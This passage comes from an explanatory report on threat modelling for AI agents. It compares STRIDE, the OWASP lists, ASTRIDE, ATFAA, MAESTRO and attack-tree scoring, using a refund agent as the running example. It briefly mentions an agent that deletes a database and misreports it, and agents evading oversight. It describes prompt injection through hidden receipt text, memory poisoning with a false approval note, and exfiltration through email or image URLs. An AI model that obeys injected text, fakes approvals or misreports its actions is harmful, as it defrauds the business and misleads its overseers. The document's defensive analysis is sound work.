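This rule would stop the agent from working if applied strictly to refunds, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves. The shop therefore has to define a conditional right that the dispatcher can check. For example, a customer could be entitled to a refund on their own order, up to the price paid, if the courier's record shows that the parcel never arrived. Refunds that depend on judgement, such as those for poor quality, would still need the model or a person to decide.

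Ramil and colleagues define elevation of privilege as an agent exceeding its authority by acting without the required permission, overspending its budget or acting after its authority expires. Checking for these violations is worthwhile, but a confused deputy can pass every check because it acts within its own authority.

### The dispute over prompt injection

STRIDE has no agreed place for prompt injection. OWASP's list of 17 threats covers it under several headings, including goal manipulation, tool misuse, memory poisoning and identity spoofing. Some proposals, such as ASTRIDE, add a new category for attacks on agents.

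Suppose a customer attaches a receipt with hidden instructions to refund another person's order to the customer's own account, written to look like a note from the support manager. An analyst could call this tampering, because the customer has changed the text that directs the model. It could be spoofing, because the customer poses as the manager. It could also be elevation of privilege, because the customer obtains a refund that only the agent can issue. The analyst could also argue that it belongs to no category, because injection is a technique and STRIDE classifies harms.

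The choice affects where the analyst looks, because Microsoft's chart assigns different categories to different elements. It also affects which controls come to mind.

| Category | Where the chart raises it | Controls it suggests | What they do about the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Processes, data stores and flows | Hashes, write permissions, filters on incoming text | The hashes still match, and a filter may miss the note |
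| Spoofing | Outside parties and processes | Logins, signed instructions, labels showing who wrote each text | The customer's login is genuine, and the model may ignore the labels |
| Elevation of privilege | Processes only | Narrower rights, checks by the dispatcher, human approval | The dispatcher refuses because the order belongs to someone else |
| None | Nowhere | Whatever a separate list recommends | Depends on that list |

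Treating this case as elevation of privilege leads to the best controls, since they work even after the note has misled the model. But if the analyst filed every injection there, they would not consider injected text in the memory or the tool list, because the chart applies elevation only to processes. Some injections also need no extra rights. For example, the same receipt could send the agent into a loop or make it save a false note about the sender's own account.

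Kohnfelder and Garg's distinction between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks lets the analyst avoid forcing prompt injection into a single category. Prompt injection is the attack, the vulnerability is that the model receives instructions and outside text in one input, and the threats are the harms that follow. The analyst can mark injection once for each flow that crosses the boundary at the model's input, then ask all six questions about what the injected text could make the agent do. This takes longer than choosing one label, but it leads to controls for each harm. Microsoft's advice not to worry about labels is sound if the team works this way, but risky if the team looks up its controls by category.

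### Comparing the questions with OWASP's Top 10

OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with developing it (OWASP, 2025). The analyst can use the list to check whether the reworded questions leave anything out. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| Top 10 entry | Example | Category that covers it |
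|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email redirects an assistant | Depends on the harm |
| 2. Tool Misuse | An agent deletes valid records after an attacker gets it to treat them as old | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| 3. Identity & Privilege Abuse | An agent uses a key that another agent passed on by accident | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool returns harmful guidance | Tampering |
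| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs a script because a web page tells it to | Elevation of privilege |
| 6. Memory & Context Poisoning | A planted note changes an assistant's answers weeks later | Tampering |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A fake agent joins a group using a copied description | Spoofing, tampering |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One false alarm leads several defence agents to shut down a network | Denial of service, in part |
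| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A worker approves a fraudulent payment because an agent vouches for it | None directly |
| 10. Rogue Agents | A coding agent deletes a database and misreports it | None directly |

STRIDE does not fully cover the last three entries. Going through the diagram one element at a time can miss a cascade, because each agent may respond reasonably to the message it receives. In the payment case, a worker approved the payment because they believed the agent, so no access control failed. A rogue agent resembles the rogue administrator described by Kohnfelder and Garg, who thought software could not fully address that threat.

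OWASP's lists also have a gap, since neither has a heading for information disclosure. Leaks appear as the result of several other attacks, because OWASP sorts threats mostly by how an attack works or which part it targets, whereas STRIDE sorts them by which security property fails. A team that used only the Top 10 could easily miss some of the ways data might leak. Using STRIDE as well takes more time but covers more threats.

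*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is based on expert judgement supported by cases. It names no example for four of its ten entries, including cascading failures and the misuse of people's trust. The examples for the other six show that these problems can happen, but provide little evidence of how often.

### How many threats STRIDE analysts find

Better questions help only if analysts who use them find the threats. Researchers have measured this for ordinary software using precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that analysts report.

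In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked master's students to analyse an online newspaper system. Ten teams, with 41 students in all, reported an average of 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Adding up the teams' results gives

precision = 211 / (211 + 49) = 81%, and recall = 211 / (211 + 387) = 35%.

One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Finding a correct threat took an average of 33 minutes of one person's time, and teams that spent longer did not find more.

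Later work found lower precision. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students, mostly in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system. Some went through the diagram element by element and the others interaction by interaction. Precision averaged 40% and 43% for the two groups, compared with 62% and 58% in the original experiment, which had larger teams and allowed about twice as much time. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two methods in precision or in correct threats per hour. The original experiment found one in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure.

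Part of the drop may come from the marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or assumptions, and one pair had 63 incorrect threats out of 70. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study in the car industry, the STRIDE team documented 27 threats, of which 12 were correct, none were incorrect and 15 had too little detail to judge. The study excluded those 15 and reported perfect precision. Counting them as incorrect would have given 12/27 = 44%, close to the students' results.

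A second team in the case study used a variant of STRIDE that concentrates on the most serious risks. This team documented only 13 threats, all correct, and 8 were high priority, compared with 4 high-priority threats for the STRIDE team. Because only one team used each method, the difference could easily reflect the people involved. Even so, a longer list of threats is clearly not always more useful.

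None of these studies involved an AI agent, and the 35% recall might overstate how well analysts would do on one. Scandariato and colleagues used Microsoft's catalogue, which the students had in front of them, to count the threats the students overlooked. An analyst who applies the same catalogue to the refund agent could find every threat it lists and still miss a poisoned memory, because the catalogue predates such attacks. OWASP's lists could replace it, but these studies did not measure how much that would help.

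The students in Mbaka and Tuma's study also found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other kinds. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students may not understand how an attacker would carry out these threats. For an agent, they include the untraceable refund (repudiation) and the confused deputy (elevation of privilege). A team short of time should therefore start with the tool dispatcher, checking whose rights each action uses and whether its cause could be traced from the log.

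## Proposals to add to or replace the six categories

Even with reworded questions, STRIDE deals poorly with prompt injection and with failures that spread between agents. Researchers and security companies have responded in four ways. Some reinterpret the six categories, and some add a category. Others keep the categories as labels but organise the search for threats by asset or by the agent's capabilities, such as memory and reasoning. A fourth group uses another framework alongside STRIDE.

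These proposals are easier to compare using a single threat to the refund agent. Suppose a customer mentions in several conversations that a manager has agreed to refund them without a return. The agent saves the note "approved for refunds without return". Three weeks later the customer asks for $60 back on a jacket they have kept, and the agent pays because of the note. The agent wrote the note itself, so the customer did not have to break into anything.

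### Keeping the six categories

New threats seem to fit the existing categories. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes software that collects and sorts threats to systems using the Model Context Protocol. The software uses a taxonomy of 38 threats, each with a primary STRIDE category. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, reinterprets each category for these systems and adds severity scores and remedies. A team that already uses STRIDE can therefore keep its diagrams, training and records.

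However, classifying a known threat is easier than finding a new one. *MCPThreatHive* acknowledges that STRIDE does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-aware methods to one company's email and reporting system. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, while the other two identified it for all four processes examined. Of the nine entries on OWASP's list for language-model applications that were relevant to the system, the STRIDE-based method covered three and the others covered four each. None of the three methods covered "excessive agency", in which a system has more power to act than it needs.

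The study covered only one system, and the researchers matched the threats to OWASP's list themselves. It also tested a particular catalogue of threats, not the six categories in general. An analyst who applied the reworded tampering question to the refund agent's memory would ask who can cause a note to be written, and would find the false note.

### Adding a category: ASTRIDE and STRIDE+LM

In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) put an A before the six letters, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". The category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in what the agent remembers or reads), unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion. Bandara and colleagues argue that existing methods have no built-in way to handle such attacks and may leave them undetected until late in development. A separate letter reminds the analyst to look for them.

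ASTRIDE is also software that turns a diagram into a list of threats:

1. The user submits a picture of a data flow diagram.
2. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, examine it separately. Each returns the threats it finds, with the affected component, the severity and a remedy.
3. A program puts the three lists into one prompt.
4. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a reasoning model, reconciles the lists and writes the final threat model.

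The prompt that Bandara and colleagues print contains the three lists but not the diagram. With that prompt, gpt-oss could not check the lists against the design, so it might well accept a mistake that all three models made.

To train and test the vision-language models, the team automatically generated about 1,200 annotated diagrams, using roughly 800 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The Llama model's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the annotations, was up to three times as high in validation as in training. The team interprets this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its examples. On one diagram, the Llama model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation.

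These results show that the models learned to write threat lists in the required form and to link components with the threats usually attached to them, but not that they can find real threats. If the generator labelled every memory store with context poisoning, a model that did the same would match those annotations perfectly without working out whether a customer can write to that memory. Its score also wouldn't drop if it missed a threat that the annotations omit.

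Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but they report neither precision nor recall. A better test would use diagrams of real systems, with threats established independently by people who had attacked or analysed those systems. Other researchers would find this test hard to run. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Mandate* that they looked for public materials to reproduce ASTRIDE and found none.

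Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, adds two categories to make STRIDE+LM. "Lack of Accountability" covers actions with no clear owner. "Misunderstanding" covers poor assessments by a model, whether it lacked context or someone interfered with it. Novack finds that 7 of 25 threats from two OWASP lists can go in the new categories and the other 18 in the original six.

Lack of accountability adds little if repudiation already includes an owner's denial of responsibility, as it does for Ramil and colleagues. Misunderstanding is more useful because it includes honest mistakes that STRIDE's usual questions about attackers would miss, such as a refund agent reading 3/4 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April. Novack works for Aiceberg, a company that helps businesses build explainability into AI systems, and the article recommends putting explainability at the core of AI governance. The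 article's count serves as an illustration and doesn't independently test the proposal.

### Organising by asset: STRIDE-AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents a method called STRIDE-AI, which starts from what a machine-learning project produces and uses, such as raw data, labels, trained models and test cases. A separate 2026 framework, also called *STRIDE-AI*, is a six-phase assessment that draws on three existing guides to AI risk. In its case study, defences cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%, which is evidence that the defences work but not that the framework is better at finding threats.

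In Mauri and Damiani's method, the analyst lists the assets, then uses failure mode and effects analysis to ask what each should do and how it could fail. The analyst then decides which security property each failure would violate and assigns the corresponding STRIDE category.

Mauri and Damiani redefine the properties for machine learning. A model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a server that responds promptly with nonsense has failed. Their definition of confidentiality compares two models. Let F be the model trained on a dataset f, and let F′ be the model trained on

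f − {e} + {r},

where e is one record and r is a random replacement. The dataset is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about any record e than they could by observing F′. For the refund agent, e might be one customer's complaint. If the retrained model reveals something about that customer which it would not reveal with another complaint in its place, the training set is not confidential.

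Their worked example is a solar-energy company that trains a model to predict equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign each sensor reading, so an attacker cannot add readings from elsewhere. But the company attaches the labels later, so the signatures do not stop an attacker from changing a label. The refund agent has the same weakness, because even if the shop signed every transcript, customers would still add their ratings afterwards.

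The method's strength is its coverage of training, testing and retraining. It is less helpful for the false note, because its asset tables have no entry for an agent's memory. The closest entry is raw data, which lists spoofing, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It omits tampering, although it describes attackers who secretly modify raw data. The method also defines integrity in terms of changes by "unauthorized third parties", but the refund agent is authorised to write notes.

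### Organising by the agent's faculties: ATFAA and SHIELD

In April 2025, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Om Narayan proposed the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) in *Securing Agentic AI*. ATFAA groups nine threats into five domains, such as reasoning and memory, and maps each threat to STRIDE. The companion framework, SHIELD, has six kinds of defence. A different paper with the main title *Securing Agentic AI* criticises STRIDE for treating architectures as static.

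| Threat | Domain | STRIDE category | Main SHIELD defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hijacking the agent's reasoning | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | Monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 2. Corrupting its objective, suddenly or gradually | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | Monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 3. Poisoning its knowledge or memory | Temporal persistence | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity checks |
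| 4. Making it take unauthorised actions | Operational execution | Elevation of privilege | Separating components, limiting privileges |
| 5. Using up its computing resources | Operational execution | Denial of service | Separating components |
| 6. Faking identities and exploiting trust | Trust boundary | Spoofing | Limiting privileges, separating components, integrity checks |
| 7. Exploiting people's trust in it | Trust boundary | Spoofing | Sharing oversight among several reviewers |
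| 8. Flooding its overseers | Governance circumvention | Denial of service | Sharing oversight among several reviewers |
| 9. Evading oversight and hiding responsibility | Governance circumvention | Repudiation | Logs nobody can alter, monitoring |

The double labels show the analyst which part of the agent to examine and which property is at risk. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), a comparison of ways to deploy agents, later also gave its threats both an ATFAA and a STRIDE category.

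Some of the mapping is strained. For example, threat 7 counts as spoofing even when the genuine agent misleads someone. A panel of seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed the categories and the feasibility of the attacks, but Narajala and Narayan state that the framework is "primarily based on theoretical analysis", literature and expert advice. They had not tested it extensively against live systems. The risk ratings also need care because some fall outside their scales. The likelihood scale stops at "high", but threat 7 is rated "very high", and threat 1's detection difficulty is rated "severe", which is not on the scale for detection difficulty.

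*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) rated 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agent guidance came first with 65.3%, and ATFAA with SHIELD scored 62.2%. The threat list began as about 1,700 suggestions from generative AI, and one certified professional did the initial review. The scores therefore don't settle how complete ATFAA is, and the three-point gap is weak evidence of which framework would help a team more.

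ATFAA is more informative about the false note. Its third threat includes "belief loops", in which an agent stores a false conclusion and later retrieves it as evidence. After paying for the jacket, the refund agent might save a second note, "refunded without return, as approved". On the next request, the agent would find two notes that agree, although both come from the same lie. SHIELD assigns integrity verification as the defence, but this relies on hashes and similar checks, which cannot show whether a note is true.

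### Using MAESTRO beside STRIDE

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), an article on the blog of the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, calls STRIDE a good starting point. Its three main objections are that STRIDE does not explicitly cover attacks on machine learning such as data poisoning, represents changing autonomous behaviour poorly, and does not account for how several agents affect one another.

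The objection about data poisoning is the weakest, because altering training data is tampering, and an analyst who includes the training set in the system diagram will consider it. The objection about interacting agents is stronger, because STRIDE can miss cascades between them. The other *Securing Agentic AI* applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network.

Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

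| Layer | Part of the refund agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, the courier's tool or agent | Impersonating an agent |
| 6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others | Access rules, any AI used for security | Poisoning a security agent's data |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Release test, monitoring | Manipulating test results |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and stored keys | Taking over a server |
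| 3. Agent frameworks | Code for the prompt builder and dispatcher | A malicious library |
| 2. Data operations | Memory, order database, training set | Tampering with stored data |
| 1. Foundation models | The model and its weights | A backdoor |

In MAESTRO, the analyst divides the system into layers and looks for threats within each layer, then across layers. The analyst then rates the risks, plans defences, and puts them in place while monitoring for new threats. Chu's later seven-layer grid also sorts attacks by delay, which MAESTRO does not.

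The search across layers is the most useful addition. Huang describes an attacker who enters through the infrastructure and plants data in the agent's store, which poisons the next model update. The false note could also poison an update. If the customer gives the refund conversation five stars, the shop may use it in the weekly retraining, and the model could learn to grant such refunds to people who have no note.

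*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together and illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. In the simplest version, the agent only passes requests to an internal database. STRIDE is enough here because replacing the agent with ordinary software would not materially change the threats. The article adds MAESTRO once the agent uses outside services and company documents. A malicious line in a vendor's file might then enter the agent's memory and lead it to treat that vendor as the company's preferred one. In the combined analysis, STRIDE's diagrams show the people involved and the trust boundaries between them.

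Layers can be as ambiguous as categories. Bishop Fox places an agent's excessive access to approval records in layer 6 at one point and in layer 4 at another. Using two frameworks also takes more time, and a small team may apply neither thoroughly.

The best evidence for MAESTRO comes from a study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to identify 48 threats and rated eight of them high risk in at least one arrangement of the system. They built working attacks that covered all eight. STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE, found 32 of the 48 fully or in part. This suggests that MAESTRO can reveal threats that STRIDE misses, but the comparison favours MAESTRO because STRIDE-GPT was scored against MAESTRO's own list. The comparison also tested STRIDE as applied by an automated tool, not by a human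 analyst.

### Describing each threat in four parts

Most of these schemes begin by asking which group a threat belongs to. Baek and colleagues, in their September 2026 taxonomy, instead describe each threat with four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩.

S is the surface, meaning the part of the agent affected. B is the boundary where the attack enters or spreads, and P is the security property the attack violates. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the attack, such as a single agent or a chain of agents. Each of the four is a set that can contain several labels.

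For the false note, S is memory and knowledge, and P is the integrity of the agent's state and knowledge. The taxonomy's entry for memory poisoning lists two boundaries, one between agent and environment and one between agent and tool. An analyst studying the refund agent would add the boundary between human and agent, because the lie arrived in a customer's message. For A, the entry lists single-agent systems and multi-agent systems whose arrangement is unclear.

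Keeping the boundary and the property separate prevents the common mistake of treating attacks with the same entry point as the same threat. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which attacks passed between agents, one changing the agents' answers and the other extracting private data. Classifying these attacks by entry point alone would group them together, although they need different defences.

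The fourth label shows where evidence is thin. Of the 22 experimental studies they examined, 16 tested single agents and only six tested groups. They included only studies with public code, data or other materials, so an absent label does not mean an attack has never been tested or would fail. The description also leaves out order and time, so it would be the same for a note that took effect within a minute as for one that took effect after three weeks.

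### Comparing what the analyst learns

| Scheme | Where the false note fits | Most useful prompt | What the analyst could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded STRIDE | Tampering | Who can cause a note to be written? | How the false belief could spread |
| ASTRIDE | Agent-specific attack (context poisoning) | Could someone poison the memory? | Which property fails |
| STRIDE+LM | Misunderstanding or tampering | Could the agent be honestly mistaken? | How the note got there |
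| STRIDE-AI | Raw data, the nearest asset | How could this data fail? | Tampering, if they follow the table |
| ATFAA | Memory poisoning; tampering and disclosure | Could the agent cite its own error as evidence? | That a hash cannot detect a false note |
| MAESTRO | Layer 2, data operations | Could the note affect another layer? | Who wrote it, without a diagram |
| Four-part taxonomy | Memory; human–agent boundary; knowledge integrity | Where did it enter, and what did it damage? | How long it could wait |

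Every scheme can classify the note, so a better reason to choose between them is what each leads the analyst to consider next. ATFAA directs attention to the second note, which appears to confirm the first. MAESTRO directs it to retraining, after which deleting the note would no longer undo the damage. Adding a letter to STRIDE would not by itself reveal either consequence.

A team could get most of these benefits by keeping the STRIDE category and adding three entries for each threat: where it enters, which part it changes, and what that part affects later. For the false note, the entries would be the customer's message, the memory, and later refunds and retraining. The shop would then know to trace the note's source, check the claimed approval with the manager, and exclude the conversation from the training set.

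### The objection to an "AI" category

Every letter in ASTRIDE except the A stands for a failed security property, which suggests the kind of control needed, while the A stands for the technology under attack. Context poisoning damages integrity and unsafe tool invocation can exceed an agent's authority, so grouping both under A gives little indication of how to stop either.

The new category also overlaps with the old ones. One analyst might record the false note under A and another under tampering, which would make their totals hard to compare. ATFAA's mapping assigns each of its nine agent threats to at least one STRIDE category, so a seventh category seems unnecessary for classification.

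A defender of ASTRIDE could reply that finding threats matters more than labelling them neatly, so an untidy category is worth having if it draws attention to attacks that analysts overlook. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison lends this some support, because a STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection. One of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" after reading the results.

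This reply justifies a reminder, but not necessarily a new category. The two methods that found prompt injection did so without adding a seventh category to STRIDE. One listed it among attacks on a system's inputs, and the other drew on databases of known AI threats. Analysts could also find it by using a checklist with STRIDE.

A new category could also name a property, which would answer the objection directly. Baek and colleagues define "goal integrity" as the agent pursuing its authorised objective without an adversary redirecting it. A customer who sends a receipt with hidden instructions violates this property, even though they were entitled to send a receipt and altered nobody else's data. None of the original six categories describes this failure well.

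Goal integrity would not cover everything under A. The false note gives the refund agent a false belief without changing its goal, which Baek and colleagues treat as a failure of knowledge integrity. Even that definition needs widening, because it refers to unauthorised changes, and the agent was allowed to write the note. Two new properties would be harder to remember than one letter, but each would suggest a control. The shop would protect the agent's goal by limiting whose text can change its task, and its knowledge by having it check a stored claim against a reliable record before paying a refund.

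## Building and scoring attack trees for agents

The false note gets the customer a refund only if the agent retrieves the note and the tool dispatcher lets the refund through. A STRIDE table would list these as separate threats to the memory, the model and the dispatcher, and an analyst could judge each one minor. An attack tree places them on a single route to the customer's goal. Several research teams have built trees or similar diagrams for agents since 2025, and most also score them. The diagrams make it easy to see where one control would block many routes. The scores need more care because some rules for combining them produce wrong results.

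### How a review of components misses a chain

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) uses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, to show how reviewing such an assistant one component at a time can miss an attack. An analyst might note that the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters what it fetches, access controls protect the model's instructions, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes, but the attack still works because it runs from the email through the model's plan to an approved tool.

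Schneider thinks STRIDE's six categories would reveal the attack if analysts applied them to the whole path. To find such paths, Schneider starts with an "evil user story" that includes an attacker, a goal and a harm. For the refund agent, one story could be "As a customer, I want the agent to believe a manager approved my refund, so that I keep both the jacket and the money." From this story, the analyst can see where the path begins and which harm to score, which would be unclear from a vaguer goal such as "compromise the agent".

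In Schneider's worked example, a malicious tool server steals a developer's credentials. The tree puts four conditions under an AND node, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. The developer must install the malicious server, its instructions must reach the agent, the server must be able to read stored credentials, and the agent must be able to contact the attacker's computer.

The example also has a small fault. One of its two ways for instructions to reach the agent is through a legitimate tool that an attacker compromises after the developer installs it. Read strictly, the tree excludes this case because its first condition requires a malicious server. Analysts can catch such faults by asking, for each condition under an AND, whether the attack could succeed without it.

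### MATRA: working back from the harm

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start with the harm and work back to the ways an attacker could cause it. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, lists the system's assets, and asks what the business would lose if a given attacker compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answer is low, moderate or high. Each serious harm then becomes the root of a tree with four levels:

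| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Harm to a named asset | Someone steals customers' records |
| Objective | Something the attacker must achieve | Manipulate the model; get the data out |
| Technique | A general way to achieve it | Indirect prompt injection; sending data with a tool |
| Vector | That technique in this particular system | Hidden text in a support email; an email to the attacker |

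The attacker needs every objective but only one vector for each. To score a vector, the analyst first rates its "capability fit", which compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. The second rating is the residual likelihood, the chance that the vector works despite the controls in place. This table combines the two:

| Capability fit | Residual likelihood low | Moderate | High |
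|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The likelihood of the whole attack is then

L = min over objectives (max over vectors L(vector)).

An attacker will choose the most promising vector for each objective, so the analyst sets each objective's likelihood to the highest among its vectors. The hardest objective limits the whole attack, so the attack's likelihood is the lowest among its objectives. The analyst scores likelihood and impact as 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, then multiplies them to get a risk score of at most 9.

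Under this rule, taking the minimum tends to overstate the risk when an attacker must achieve two objectives, because the chance of achieving both is never more than the chance of achieving the harder one, and is often less. Taking the maximum understates the risk when an attacker has several vectors, because three moderate vectors give a better chance of success than one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and advise analysts to look at the full set of vectors as well.

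### Recomputing the OpenClaw scores

The case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a memory. Its imagined user is a developer who runs an online booking platform alone, gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and lets it answer customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues identified nine harms and rated eight of them high impact. They worked through three in detail:

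| Harm | Cause | Control | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandbox | 9 | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Limits on email recipients, cleaning of replies | 9 | 3 |
| Overloaded database | Competitor | Limits on queries | 9 | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records | Accident | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

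In the theft, a customer emails an attachment containing hidden instructions, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The sandbox blocks a direct upload by cutting the agent's commands off from the network, but the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still email the records. The agent can also put the records in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram fetches the image automatically. At least one vector for each objective therefore stays high, and the score is 3 × 3 = 9 with or without the sandbox.

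The fall to 3 does not follow so easily. Limiting recipients and cleaning replies lowers the residual likelihood of each way out. In the combination table, a low residual likelihood gives a low result only if the capability fit is low or moderate. If the fit is high, the result is moderate, and the risk is

min(3, 2) × 3 = 6.

MATRA gives a low-skilled attacker a high fit for any vector that needs little skill. Van hamme and colleagues say this customer needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message, which points to a score of 6. A score of 3 would apply only if every way of getting the data out needed at least moderate skill.

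The same question applies to the overloaded database, where a competitor of moderate skill plants an instruction on a web page and the agent runs a query that ties up the database. An attacker of moderate skill has a high fit for every vector except those that need high skill, so the score with query limits is 6 unless getting the agent to run such a query counts as needing high skill.

The records can also be corrupted without an attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. For accidents, MATRA replaces capability fit with the inherent chance of the mistake, which it rates moderate. The combination table would then give a high likelihood and a score of 9, because no control makes the model less likely to err. Van hamme and colleagues instead cap the likelihood at the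 inherent chance. This is sensible, since a missing control does not make mistakes more common, but it departs from the table. They also use the high impact of deliberate corruption, although their assessment rates the impact of accidental corruption as moderate. With moderate impact, the scores would be 4 and 2.

The case study's practical advice still holds after these corrections, because each control that lowered a published score also lowers the recomputed one. Manipulating the model remains highly likely in every configuration of the theft, since the agent has to read customers' emails. The best controls therefore limit what the agent can do once the model has been manipulated. But a company that accepts any risk of 3 or below should not rely on the published numbers.

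The ratings also come from expert judgement. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 test attacks on a variant called QClaw succeeded. Attempts to get data out succeeded 12 times out of 15, which fits MATRA's high rating for that objective. Attacks in a category that included tampering with critical data succeeded only 2 times out of 15. The two studies used different systems, so these figures don't refute MATRA's ratings, but a team could use similar tests to set its own residual likelihoods, as Van hamme and colleagues suggest.

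### Attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) takes its scores from known software vulnerabilities instead of expert ratings. It examines an assistant that uses health records and outside tools to answer questions from patients and clinicians. An earlier study by the same pair, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rated attacks on this assistant by likelihood and impact. The new study turns the trees into attack-defence trees by attaching each defence to the step it makes harder.

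Every path in these trees uses an ordered AND, which requires its steps to happen in sequence, with a precondition before an execution step. To inject a prompt, for instance, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, perhaps with a stolen login, and then sends the malicious text. The false note attack has the same structure, because asking for the refund achieves nothing until the agent has saved the note.

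Each step gets an exploitability score from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | 0.85 over a network, down to 0.20 for physical access |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 0.77 if not, 0.44 if so |
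| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | 0.85 for none, 0.62 for a user, 0.27 for an administrator |
| UI, user interaction | Whether someone else must do something | 0.85 if not, 0.62 if so |

An attack that anyone can carry out over the internet scores 3.89, the maximum. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's account, the score is 2.84. Nagaraja and Bahsi match each step to a similar published vulnerability and use its factors.

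An OR node takes its highest child's score, and an AND node takes its lowest child's score. In an ordered AND, the execution step first gets low complexity if most of the possible preconditions have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie. The node then takes the lower of the precondition and execution scores. The reasoning is that an easy way in usually leaves the attacker well placed for the next step.

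The analyst adds the impact once, at the root, using the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The analyst caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A serious loss of one property, such as confidentiality, contributes 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.

In a toy example, a path has two possible preconditions, one scoring 2.8 with low complexity and the other 1.6 with high complexity. The attacker can choose the easier one, so the precondition score is 2.8. One low and one high rating make a tie, so the execution step gets high complexity (the paper mistakenly calls this majority "tie-free"). Nagaraja and Bahsi then assume an execution score of 2.1 for illustration, although the formula cannot produce that value at high complexity (the nearest possible values are 2.2 and 1.6). The path scores min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1, and adding the impact gives 5.7.

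In the healthcare study, 13 of the 15 branches received the same final score of 7.5. The exceptions were intercepting a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores are so similar because most of the attacks work over a network without special access, and each goal harms only one property. The scores are therefore little help in deciding which attack to worry about first. The CVSS user guide also warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk, because CVSS measures a vulnerability's severity.

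The method is more informative when it compares defences. For prompt injection, the study considered five ways of reaching the model's input and four sets of defences:

| Defences | Precondition | Execution | Path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Make all five ways in harder | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
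| Add guardrails to the prompt | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Make all five harder and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

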